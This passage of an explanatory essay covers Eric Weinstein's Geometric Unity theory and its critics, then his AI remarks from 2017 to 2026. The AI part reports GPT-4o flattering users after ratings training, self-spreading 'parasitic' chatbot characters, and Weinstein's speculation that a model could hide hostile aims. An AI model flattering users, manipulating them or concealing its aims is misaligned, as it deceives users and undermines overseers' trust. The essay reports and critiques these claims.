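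The forces come from the symmetries of the ten crossing directions. With the six-four split these form the group Spin(6,4), whose largest compact subgroup is, up to a minor identification,

$$\mathrm{Spin}(6)\times\mathrm{Spin}(4) \cong SU(4)\times SU(2)\times SU(2).$$

Jogesh Pati and Abdus Salam proposed this group in 1974, in a theory that treats electrons and neutrinos as quarks of a fourth colour. Weinstein then pairs the ten directions into five complex ones, which reduces the group to $U(3)\times U(2)$. This smaller group has 13 dimensions, while the Standard Model's group has 12. The extra dimension would correspond to a new force unless a further condition removes it.

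All this depends on the reversed sign. Without it the split is seven and three, the compact group is different, and the last step fails because odd numbers of directions can't be paired off. The draft gives reasons why nature might favour the two reductions, but no mechanism that forces them. Weinstein overstates the case when he says, in Into the Impossible's *Eric Weinstein 2025 UCSD Lecture Dark Energy*, that the construction is "the entire universe without making any choices".

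Nature has three families, and Weinstein uses a second field on Y for the others. This field is a spinor that also carries a direction, so it has 14 × 128 = 1,792 components. The table shows how the two fields break up along the slice.

| Piece | Components | Weinstein's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The plain spinor | 4 × 32 = 128 | First family |
| Spinor part of the second field | 4 × 32 = 128 | Second family |
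| Another spinor piece of the second field | 4 × 32 = 128 | Third family, an "imposter" |
| Spin-3/2 piece | 12 × 32 = 384 | 16 new particles of spin 3/2 |
| Remaining spin-1/2 piece | 4 × 288 = 1,152 | 144 new particles of spin 1/2 |

In Geometric Unity, the third family is an imposter because it comes from the same part of the second field as the new particles. Superphysics' *Observed Field Content* includes Weinstein's argument that it resembles the other two families only at low energy. So far the resemblance is close. In 2021 the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider found that W bosons decay to taus, which belong to the third family, as often as to muons, to within about 1 per cent.

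Weinstein rejects the complaint that he makes no predictions, and he is partly right, because in April 2021 he posted the charges of the new particles. But he gave no masses, so if a collider fails to find the particles, he can answer that they are too heavy for it. He said that sharper predictions would require colleagues who specialise in quantum field theory. That month he also suggested looking for the extra force if Fermilab's new measurement of the muon's magnetism held up. The measurement did, but in 2025 theorists revised the Standard Model's prediction and the discrepancy between the two largely disappeared.

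The theory's spin-3/2 particles raise a separate problem. In 1969 Giorgio Velo and Daniel Zwanziger showed that charged fields of this spin can carry signals faster than light. Weinstein raised the result himself at his 2025 lecture and said he didn't know whether it applied to his theory.

### The shiab operator

General relativity and gauge theory both use curvature, but they treat it differently. Einstein's equation uses only part of the curvature, which he extracted by contraction, a kind of averaging that combines the directions of a small patch of surface with the directions in which a vector turns when carried around it. Gauge transformations rotate the second set and leave the first alone. If $P$ is Einstein's contraction, $F$ the curvature and $h$ a gauge transformation, then in general

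$$P(h^{-1}Fh) \neq h^{-1}P(F)\,h.$$

Weinstein's remedy is the "shiab" operator, short for "ship in a bottle". He adds a field $\varepsilon$ that takes values in the gauge group, and uses it to rotate a fixed object $\Phi$ that does the contracting. In outline, the operator is

$$F \mapsto [\varepsilon^{-1}\Phi\,\varepsilon,\; F].$$

A gauge transformation turns $\varepsilon$ into $\varepsilon h$ and $F$ into $h^{-1}Fh$. Both entries in the bracket then rotate the same way, and so does the result. Weinstein uses this operator to write a first-order equation meant to replace Einstein's and Dirac's. Every solution also solves a second-order equation meant to cover the other forces and the Higgs field. He had used the same relation between first- and second-order equations in his dissertation.

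The trick makes the contraction compatible with gauge transformations. But a compensating field like $\varepsilon$ can do that for many expressions, so choosing the right $\Phi$ requires another criterion. In Superphysics' *The Family of Shiab Operators*, Weinstein describes a family of candidates. He writes that he once used the Bianchi identity to pick the best one, but can no longer find his notes or reconstruct the argument. His main equation therefore contains an operator he has not fully specified.

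### Nguyen and Polya's objections

Timothy Nguyen, who also criticised Weinstein's economics, and a co-author using the pseudonym Theo Polya published *A Response to Geometric Unity* in February 2021, before the draft came out. They had to reconstruct the theory from Weinstein's videos, and they gave 25 timestamps so that readers could check the reconstruction.

Nguyen and Polya's first objection was to the shiab operator. To define it, Weinstein matches the generators of his gauge group with differential forms on Y. The numbers agree, since the group $U(128)$ has $128^2 = 16{,}384$ generators and there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ independent forms at each point. Nguyen and Polya argued that the match requires complex numbers, which would enlarge the group and ruin the quantum theory.

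The draft has a reasonable answer to the mathematical half of this. The generators are anti-Hermitian matrices. Some of the products Weinstein needs are Hermitian, so he multiplies those by $i$, which makes them anti-Hermitian without enlarging the group. The physical half is harder to answer. Because Y has seven positive and seven negative directions, the group is really $U(64,64)$, and half of its 16,384 generators are non-compact. In an ordinary Yang-Mills theory, the corresponding fields would have negative energy, and nothing would stop the vacuum from decaying. Weinstein acknowledged in 2025 that he didn't know how nature handles this.

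The second objection concerns quantum anomalies. In four dimensions, physicists test for the simplest kind by adding up the cubes of the particles' charges, and positive and negative charges can cancel. In 14 dimensions they have to add up eighth powers, which are never negative, so left-handed fields can cancel only against right-handed ones. Nguyen and Polya concluded that the theory was anomalous, and that any straightforward repair would shrink the gauge group until the shiab operator no longer worked.

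Weinstein could avoid the anomalies without changing the group. In the draft he proposes that nature is fundamentally symmetric between left and right and only appears asymmetric at low energy. If every left-handed field has a right-handed partner with the same charges, the anomalies cancel. He would still have to show that his fields, including those of spin 3/2, pair up this way and explain why we see only one half of each pair. The draft sketches an explanation but does not calculate the anomaly.

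Their third objection was to supersymmetry, a symmetry between matter particles and force carriers that Weinstein had said the theory would have. The smallest spinor in 14 dimensions has 64 real components. In four dimensions, this gives 16 supersymmetries. Each changes a particle's spin by a half, so some massless particles would need a spin of 4 or more. Physicists know of no consistent interacting theory in flat space with a finite number of such particles, which is why supergravity is limited to at most eleven dimensions.

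In the 2025 lecture Weinstein replied that physicists apply supersymmetry to the wrong space. Two supersymmetry transformations usually add up to a shift in spacetime, but in his version they would add up to a shift in the gauge potential. The limit on dimensions assumes the usual version, so it may not apply to his. This is only an outline so far, because Weinstein still has to write down the full set of transformations and show that his equations are symmetric under them.

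Nguyen and Polya also complained that details were missing. The draft gives many of them, including equations and lists of particles, but does not specify the choice of operator.

Weinstein responded to the critique mainly by attacking Nguyen and Polya. He accused both of bad motives, according to Decoding the Gurus, a podcast that interviewed Nguyen, and objected to Polya's anonymity. Nguyen had signed the paper with his own name. Readers can reasonably ask for a name if they want to know about an author's motives, but anyone with the training can check the algebra without knowing who wrote it.

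### Reception since 2021

In April 2021 the cosmologist Richard Easther told *Vice* that the theory had had "no visible impact" and looked "massively undercooked" after du Sautoy's publicity. The draft had been out for less than two weeks, a short time to assess a theory that uses 14-dimensional geometry. More than five years later, still no group of physicists has taken it up.

The best-known exchange since then was between Weinstein and the physicist Sean Carroll, on the broadcaster Piers Morgan's YouTube show on 23 May 2025. Carroll argued that the draft lacked what physicists would need to use it. Weinstein accused Carroll of casting aspersions on him and, according to Decoding the Gurus' *Eric Weinstein vs. Sean Carroll* (2025), also brought up his claim to the Seiberg-Witten equations. Carroll told his podcast listeners that it was "not a productive conversation" and that they had no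 real reason to watch it.

Mind Matters' *When Physicists Clash Over an Allegedly Pointless Universe* (2025) covered a response more sympathetic to Weinstein from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who argued that physicists publish plenty of speculative work that is no better supported than his. That is a fair criticism of the double standard, but it is not a reason to believe Geometric Unity.

### Dark energy

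In April 2025 Weinstein presented part of the theory to the physics department at the University of California, San Diego, where Keating works. His subject was dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. In empty space, Einstein's equation with dark energy reads

$$G_{\mu\nu} + \Lambda g_{\mu\nu} = 0,$$

where $G_{\mu\nu}$ is Einstein's curvature term, $g_{\mu\nu}$ the metric and $\Lambda$ the cosmological constant. The divergence of $G_{\mu\nu}$, a kind of derivative, is always zero, so the other term's must be zero too. The metric already has zero derivative, which leaves $\partial_\nu\Lambda = 0$. So $\Lambda$ has to be the same everywhere and at all times, and the theory does not explain its value.

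Weinstein calls the cosmological constant term, $\Lambda g_{\mu\nu}$, preposterous and wants to replace it with a field. A gauge transformation adds the same extra piece to every connection, so the extra pieces cancel when one connection is subtracted from another. Weinstein replaces the term with such a difference, a modified form of torsion. It can vary from place to place and over time, so he predicts that dark energy is "not going to be a constant".

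The timing was good. A month earlier, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey telescope in Arizona that maps millions of galaxies, had published evidence that dark energy is weakening. Its team describes dark energy by $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and lets this change with the size of the universe, $a$, which is 1 today:

$$w(a) = w_0 + w_a(1-a).$$

A cosmological constant has $w_0 = -1$ and $w_a = 0$. When the team combined its data with the cosmic microwave background and supernovae, a changing $w$ fit better than a cosmological constant at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue. Physicists usually require 5 sigma to claim a discovery. The 4.2 figure came from the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae and fell to 3.2 after that survey recalibrated them later in 2025.

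Weinstein welcomes the DESI results but doesn't rely on them. He told Keating that if they didn't hold up, "I wouldn't change my tune", because he had thought the cosmological constant artificial since the 1980s. If he would keep his view either way, the DESI results are at most a weak test of it.

A firm detection of changing dark energy would not single out his theory either. Cosmologists have studied changing dark energy since the 1980s, most often as quintessence, a field that slowly loses energy as the universe expands. Weinstein objects that such models add new fields without explaining them, but cosmologists can use them to calculate $w$ at each stage of the expansion and compare it with the data. The fit behind DESI's 4.2 sigma has $w_0 = -0.75$ and $w_a = -0.86$, so $w$ crossed $-1$ when the universe was about 71 per cent of its present size. The simplest quintessence models can't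 cross $-1$, so a rival theory could do better. Weinstein has given a formula for his new term but no values of $w_0$ and $w_a$ and no date for a crossing. To get them, he would have to settle on a shiab operator and solve his equations for an expanding universe.

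## What Weinstein has said about AI, 2017 to 2026

Weinstein's remarks on AI go back to 2017, when he was at Thiel Capital and Geometric Unity existed only as a lecture. At first he warned about programs too simple to count as intelligent, but by 2026 he was more worried about very capable ones.

### Artificial outelligence

The website Big Think released a short video of Weinstein on 22 May 2017, according to The Portal Wiki's *AI Can Now Self-Reproduce*. In it he complains that alarm about superintelligent machines has distracted people from a nearer danger, software that reproduces itself. He says a car has counterparts to most of the body's systems, such as a skeleton and a brain, but can't reproduce. Software can, because many programming languages have a "spawn" command that lets a running program launch daughter programs. He argues that once programs reproduce, selection can act on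 them, and people might end up breeding programs that they can't easily switch off.

The next day he posted a definition of artificial outelligence as an unintelligent computer system "that evolves by hijacking the minds it dupes & outwits". The Portal Wiki's *Artificial Outelligence* preserves the post.

His model is the mirror orchid. Its lowest petal looks like a female wasp, and the flower smells like one. A male tries to mate with the petal and leaves with pollen, which he delivers if another orchid fools him. This saves the plant the energy of making nectar. Flowers that fool more males leave more seed, so the wasps' mistakes have shaped the petal over many generations.

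On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019, Weinstein added the example of the *Lampsilis* mussel, which grows a flap of flesh that looks like a small fish. When a bass bites it, the mussel's young clamp onto the bass's gills, feed on it for a while and drop off somewhere else. In both cases, the choices of the animal with the better brain shape the trick used to exploit it.

He also told Fridman what selection needs: variation within a population, heredity and differential success. Breeders put the same conditions into one equation,

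$$R = h^2 S,$$

where $S$ is how far the individuals that reproduce differ from the average in some trait, $h^2$ is the share of that difference their offspring inherit, and $R$ is the change in the average after one generation. If all the individuals are alike, or all reproduce equally, $S$ is zero. If offspring don't resemble their parents, $h^2$ is zero. Intelligence doesn't come into it.

Weinstein's software example in the Fridman interview is a program that writes letters like those of the Nigerian email scams, varies them, and keeps whichever versions bring in Bitcoin. Such a program doesn't need to understand the letters to find the ones that earn more. Suppose one version earns twice as much per letter as the rest but starts as one letter in a thousand. If the program sends out each version in proportion to its earnings in the previous round, the better one makes up half of all letters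 after ten rounds and 99.9 per cent after twenty.

The letters might not become more convincing, though. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in 2012 that scammers do well to send implausible letters, because each reply takes them hours of work and an implausible letter gets replies only from the most gullible. Scammers whose program handled the correspondence wouldn't have to do that work, so they would have more to gain from fooling everyone else.

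In the 2017 video Weinstein said that "in this framework" he saw no existential risk. He thought such programs might even serve as a warning shot before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. His view of the risk is plausible for a parasite that lives off people's money and attention, since it would lose both if they died. But selection can favor a parasite that eventually wipes out its hosts. A parasitic fungus, for example, has helped drive dozens of frog species to extinction.

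He sounded less relaxed in 2019. He called artificial life "terrifying in and of itself" and worried that he might bring such things about by describing them. The literary agent John Brockman had invited an essay from him on the idea and then refused to print it. When Fridman mentioned that OpenAI was holding back a new text generator for fear of misuse, Weinstein said he was delighted. (OpenAI released the full model, GPT-2, that November.)

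He didn't claim to know what should be done. He could argue for working openly on containing the technology, or for saying nothing and hoping that very few people could build it. But he wanted researchers to spend more of their time on what would happen if they succeeded. He recommended *The Bridge on the River Kwai*, a film in which British prisoners of war take such pride in building a good bridge that they collaborate with their Japanese captors.

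### What does the selecting

Weinstein said in 2017 that he couldn't find anything missing from the equation. Software can copy itself easily, but useful variation is harder to produce. A spawn command starts another process without changing the code, and random changes to ordinary code usually break it. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray avoided this problem with Tierra, a simulated computer whose simple machine language could survive many mutations. Some of his self-copying programs evolved into parasites that had lost their own copying instructions and used those of neighbouring programs. Tierra was therefore a working precedent for Weinstein's general idea, though its parasites exploited other programs rather than people.

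Language models remove much of the difficulty, because a program can now vary a message instead of its own code. Weinstein came close to making this point in 2019, when he said that a "nightmare machine" would have a small set of parts rich enough to express anything, similar to the set the immune system combines to match invaders it has never encountered. A language model fits that description because it can write any letter.

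By March 2025 he was applying the idea to machine learning. In remarks that The Portal Wiki reproduces, he describes users who reward a model by telling it that it is doing well and punish it by switching to another. OpenAI ran into a related problem that April, after it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said its changes, including the ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

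Users' weakness for praise shaped the chatbot's flattery, much as wasps' eyesight shaped the orchid's petal. But OpenAI made the copies of the chatbot and could stop making them, so a commercial chatbot is more like a farm crop than a wild orchid. Customers can still influence the company's decisions. Many protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back for subscribers.

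Some chatbot characters resembled the orchid more closely. In September 2025 Adele Lopez wrote on the forum LessWrong that these characters had been appearing since the spring, mostly in GPT-4o. By her account, users came to believe they had woken a conscious being, and some then posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out the same character in other people's chats. Lopez called the characters parasitic. The comparison with artificial outelligence is not Weinstein's, but his three conditions can be used to test it.

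| System | What varies | What makes the copies | What decides which copies last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror orchid | Shape and scent of the flower | The plant, through seed | Wasps' mistakes |
| Weinstein's scam program | Wording of the letters | The program | Victims' payments |
| Commercial chatbot | Versions of the model | The company | The company, partly guided by users |
| Chatbot character | Prompts and posts | Users | What users keep and repost |

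Heredity is the condition that the characters least clearly meet. A seed prompt may carry a character from one chat to the next, or the model may adopt the same mystical manner whenever someone encourages it. In the second case, the seeds pass on little and selection has little to act on. An experimenter could test this by giving one model the seeds and, separately, equally mystical prompts from elsewhere, then comparing the characters that emerge. Lopez's collection of public posts can't separate the two explanations or show how common the characters were.

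In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive is more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. His worry overlaps with Weinstein's.

### Automation and the wait for AGI

Two months after the Big Think video, Weinstein talked to Sean Illing of Vox about automation and capitalism. He argued that machines had long pushed workers out of dull, repetitive jobs into better ones, but that software now threatened repetitive work at every skill level. He also said that schools and universities mostly train people to repeat things. He thought the economy might have to become more capitalist and more socialist at once, with greater freedom for the few who can do original work and much more support for people who can no longer earn a living in the market.

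Weinstein returned to the subject of repetition in July 2025, when the podcaster Steven Bartlett interviewed him for The Diary Of A CEO episode *Jeffrey Epstein Was A Front! The Collapse Has Already Started!* When Bartlett raised a sudden leap to AGI, Weinstein replied that people had learned by rote to wait for AGI, and that the problems would arrive well before it. He said that most human talk is already what a language model produces. As an example, he said that Bartlett's assistant had greeted him with "there he is, the man, the myth", and that he knew what was coming next. He called intelligence "a last resort for us" and argued that a machine can therefore replace much of what people do without being intelligent.

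One of his examples was radiology, where a system can learn from huge numbers of labelled scans. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had already said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet American programmes offered a record number of training places in 2025. Reading scans is only part of the job, and hospitals want a doctor to be responsible for the result. A profession can therefore outlast the automation of its main task for some years, but not necessarily indefinitely.

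Similarly, Weinstein expects law to hold out against AI for a while because courts won't soon accept AI lawyers. He also borrowed the phrase "AI complementarity" from Malaney, his wife and co-author in economics, who uses it for a golden age in which people and machines do better together than either does alone. Chess had such a period, which ended when the human partner only held the program back. He said that "every occupation that is named is over", so his career advice was to be flexible and learn to think across disciplines.

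The other half of his case concerned weapons. He told Bartlett that AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had already changed the balance of power in the world, and that someone might use such knowledge to make proteins that attach only to an enemy's cells. This skips several steps, because an attacker would first have to find a sequence that folds into a useful shape, which is a different problem from predicting the shape of a known sequence. Other AI programs can now do that too, but the attacker would still have to make the protein and get it into people's bodies.

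Weinstein also talked about drones with on-board cameras that a pilot uses to steer them into a vehicle or a person. These drones support his view that the long technological stagnation is ending, but a human pilot does the work that AI would do in an autonomous weapon.

Weinstein did say that AI does badly "where there isn't much data", and gave orphan proteins, which resemble no others, as an example. That was a fair description of AlphaFold, which gets much of its accuracy from comparing a protein with its relatives.

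### The trash can corpus

In his late August 2026 *All-In* interview with David Friedberg, Weinstein predicted that AI systems would find value in the "trash can corpus", the ideas that scientists have rejected and ridiculed. Geometric Unity is one such idea, and he expects it to prevail. He also expects a private Chinese model to cast doubt on string theory.

This prediction is hard to reconcile with what he told Bartlett. A rejected theory is usually a one-off, like an orphan protein, and much of a model's training text about it will consist of other people's reasons for rejecting it. A model that had learned only to imitate text would tend to repeat those reasons. To do better, it would need some way to determine that the majority was wrong.

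A mathematical proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, and a program can check every step once someone has put it into a formal language. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Mukunda (2026) reports in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that they took 88 hours. In November Levent Alpoge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked out the proof with the company's model Claude. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes Alpoge's account of guiding the model until "Claude began to leave me in awe".

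Both results came after Weinstein's prediction, and they count against his 2025 view of what AI is bad at, since nobody had a solution for the models to copy. They give less support to the trash can corpus idea, because these were among the most admired problems in mathematics and nobody had discarded them.

Checking matters even more for rejected ideas, because most of them are wrong. Suppose one in a thousand is right, and a test passes 90 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The chance that an idea which passes is right is then

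$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.018,$$

or less than 2 per cent. A proof checker lets almost no wrong proofs through, so nearly everything that passes is worth having. With a looser test, the model mostly moves rubbish from one heap to another.

Physics has no test quite as strict. A program can check whether a theory's equations are consistent with each other, which would rule out many bad ideas. But Geometric Unity can't be fully checked this way until someone settles which shiab operator belongs in its main equation. String theory does well on such checks, so a model that rated theories by consistency might support the physicists Weinstein opposes. A theory can also be consistent without describing our universe. The Navier-Stokes result, for example, settles what the equations imply but not how closely a real fluid follows them.

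Experiments can rule out theories that proof checkers can't, but they sometimes can't distinguish between two theories. In Hendrik Lorentz's theory, objects shrink as they move through an invisible medium called the ether. The final form of his theory made the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity, including the failure of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley to detect the ether in 1887. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's version because it assumed less, and it led to general relativity. Rewarding a model only for matching measurements would not have favored either theory.

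Where theories disagree, existing data could settle some cases quickly. If an AI model could solve Weinstein's equations for an expanding universe, it could immediately compare the result with DESI's measurements of dark energy. The new particles he predicts are harder to test for because he doesn't give their masses.

Some physicists expect AI to overtake them. At a meeting in Denver in March 2026, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard told a session on careers for young physicists that "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not" (Chua, 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*).

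Physicists have also revived good ideas that had been discarded without the help of AI, and string theory is among the best examples. In the early 1970s most of them gave it up as a theory of the strong nuclear force, partly because it contained an unwanted massless spin-2 particle. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz pointed out that a particle of gravity would have those properties, but few of their colleagues took much notice for ten years.

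The forecast about a Chinese model would be easy to fulfil and would prove little. Smolin and others published the case against string theory long ago, and any model trained on their work can repeat it. Chinese developers can train their models on the same physics papers as everyone else. A calculation that string theorists had missed would be much better evidence.

### Hannibal Lecter and the portable weapon

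Weinstein was far less hopeful about selling AI to the public, and told Friedberg that its commercial release was "insane". He compared Anthropic's product to Hannibal Lecter, the murderous psychiatrist in Thomas Harris's novels, being hired out as a consultant. He likened letting people use it at home to selling a portable nuclear weapon.

The comparison to Lecter is about the aims an AI might have, since Lecter gives investigators brilliant advice while pursuing aims of his own. A bomb has no aims, and the danger depends on who buys it. Both are very different from the scam program of 2019, which had no aims and harmed one victim at a time.

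The Lecter comparison depends on an unsupported assumption that the model has hostile aims and can hide them. The nuclear comparison is too strong in that a bomb is good only for destruction, while most people use AI for ordinary work. But it misses a way in which AI is harder to control. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them.

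Friedberg replied that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are already out. If the danger is home access, stopping Anthropic's sales wouldn't remove it. This is a good answer for existing open models, but it applies less to more powerful ones, because governments and companies can still decide whether to release those. The reply is also weaker support for selling access than it might seem. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, but nobody can do this with copies people have already downloaded.
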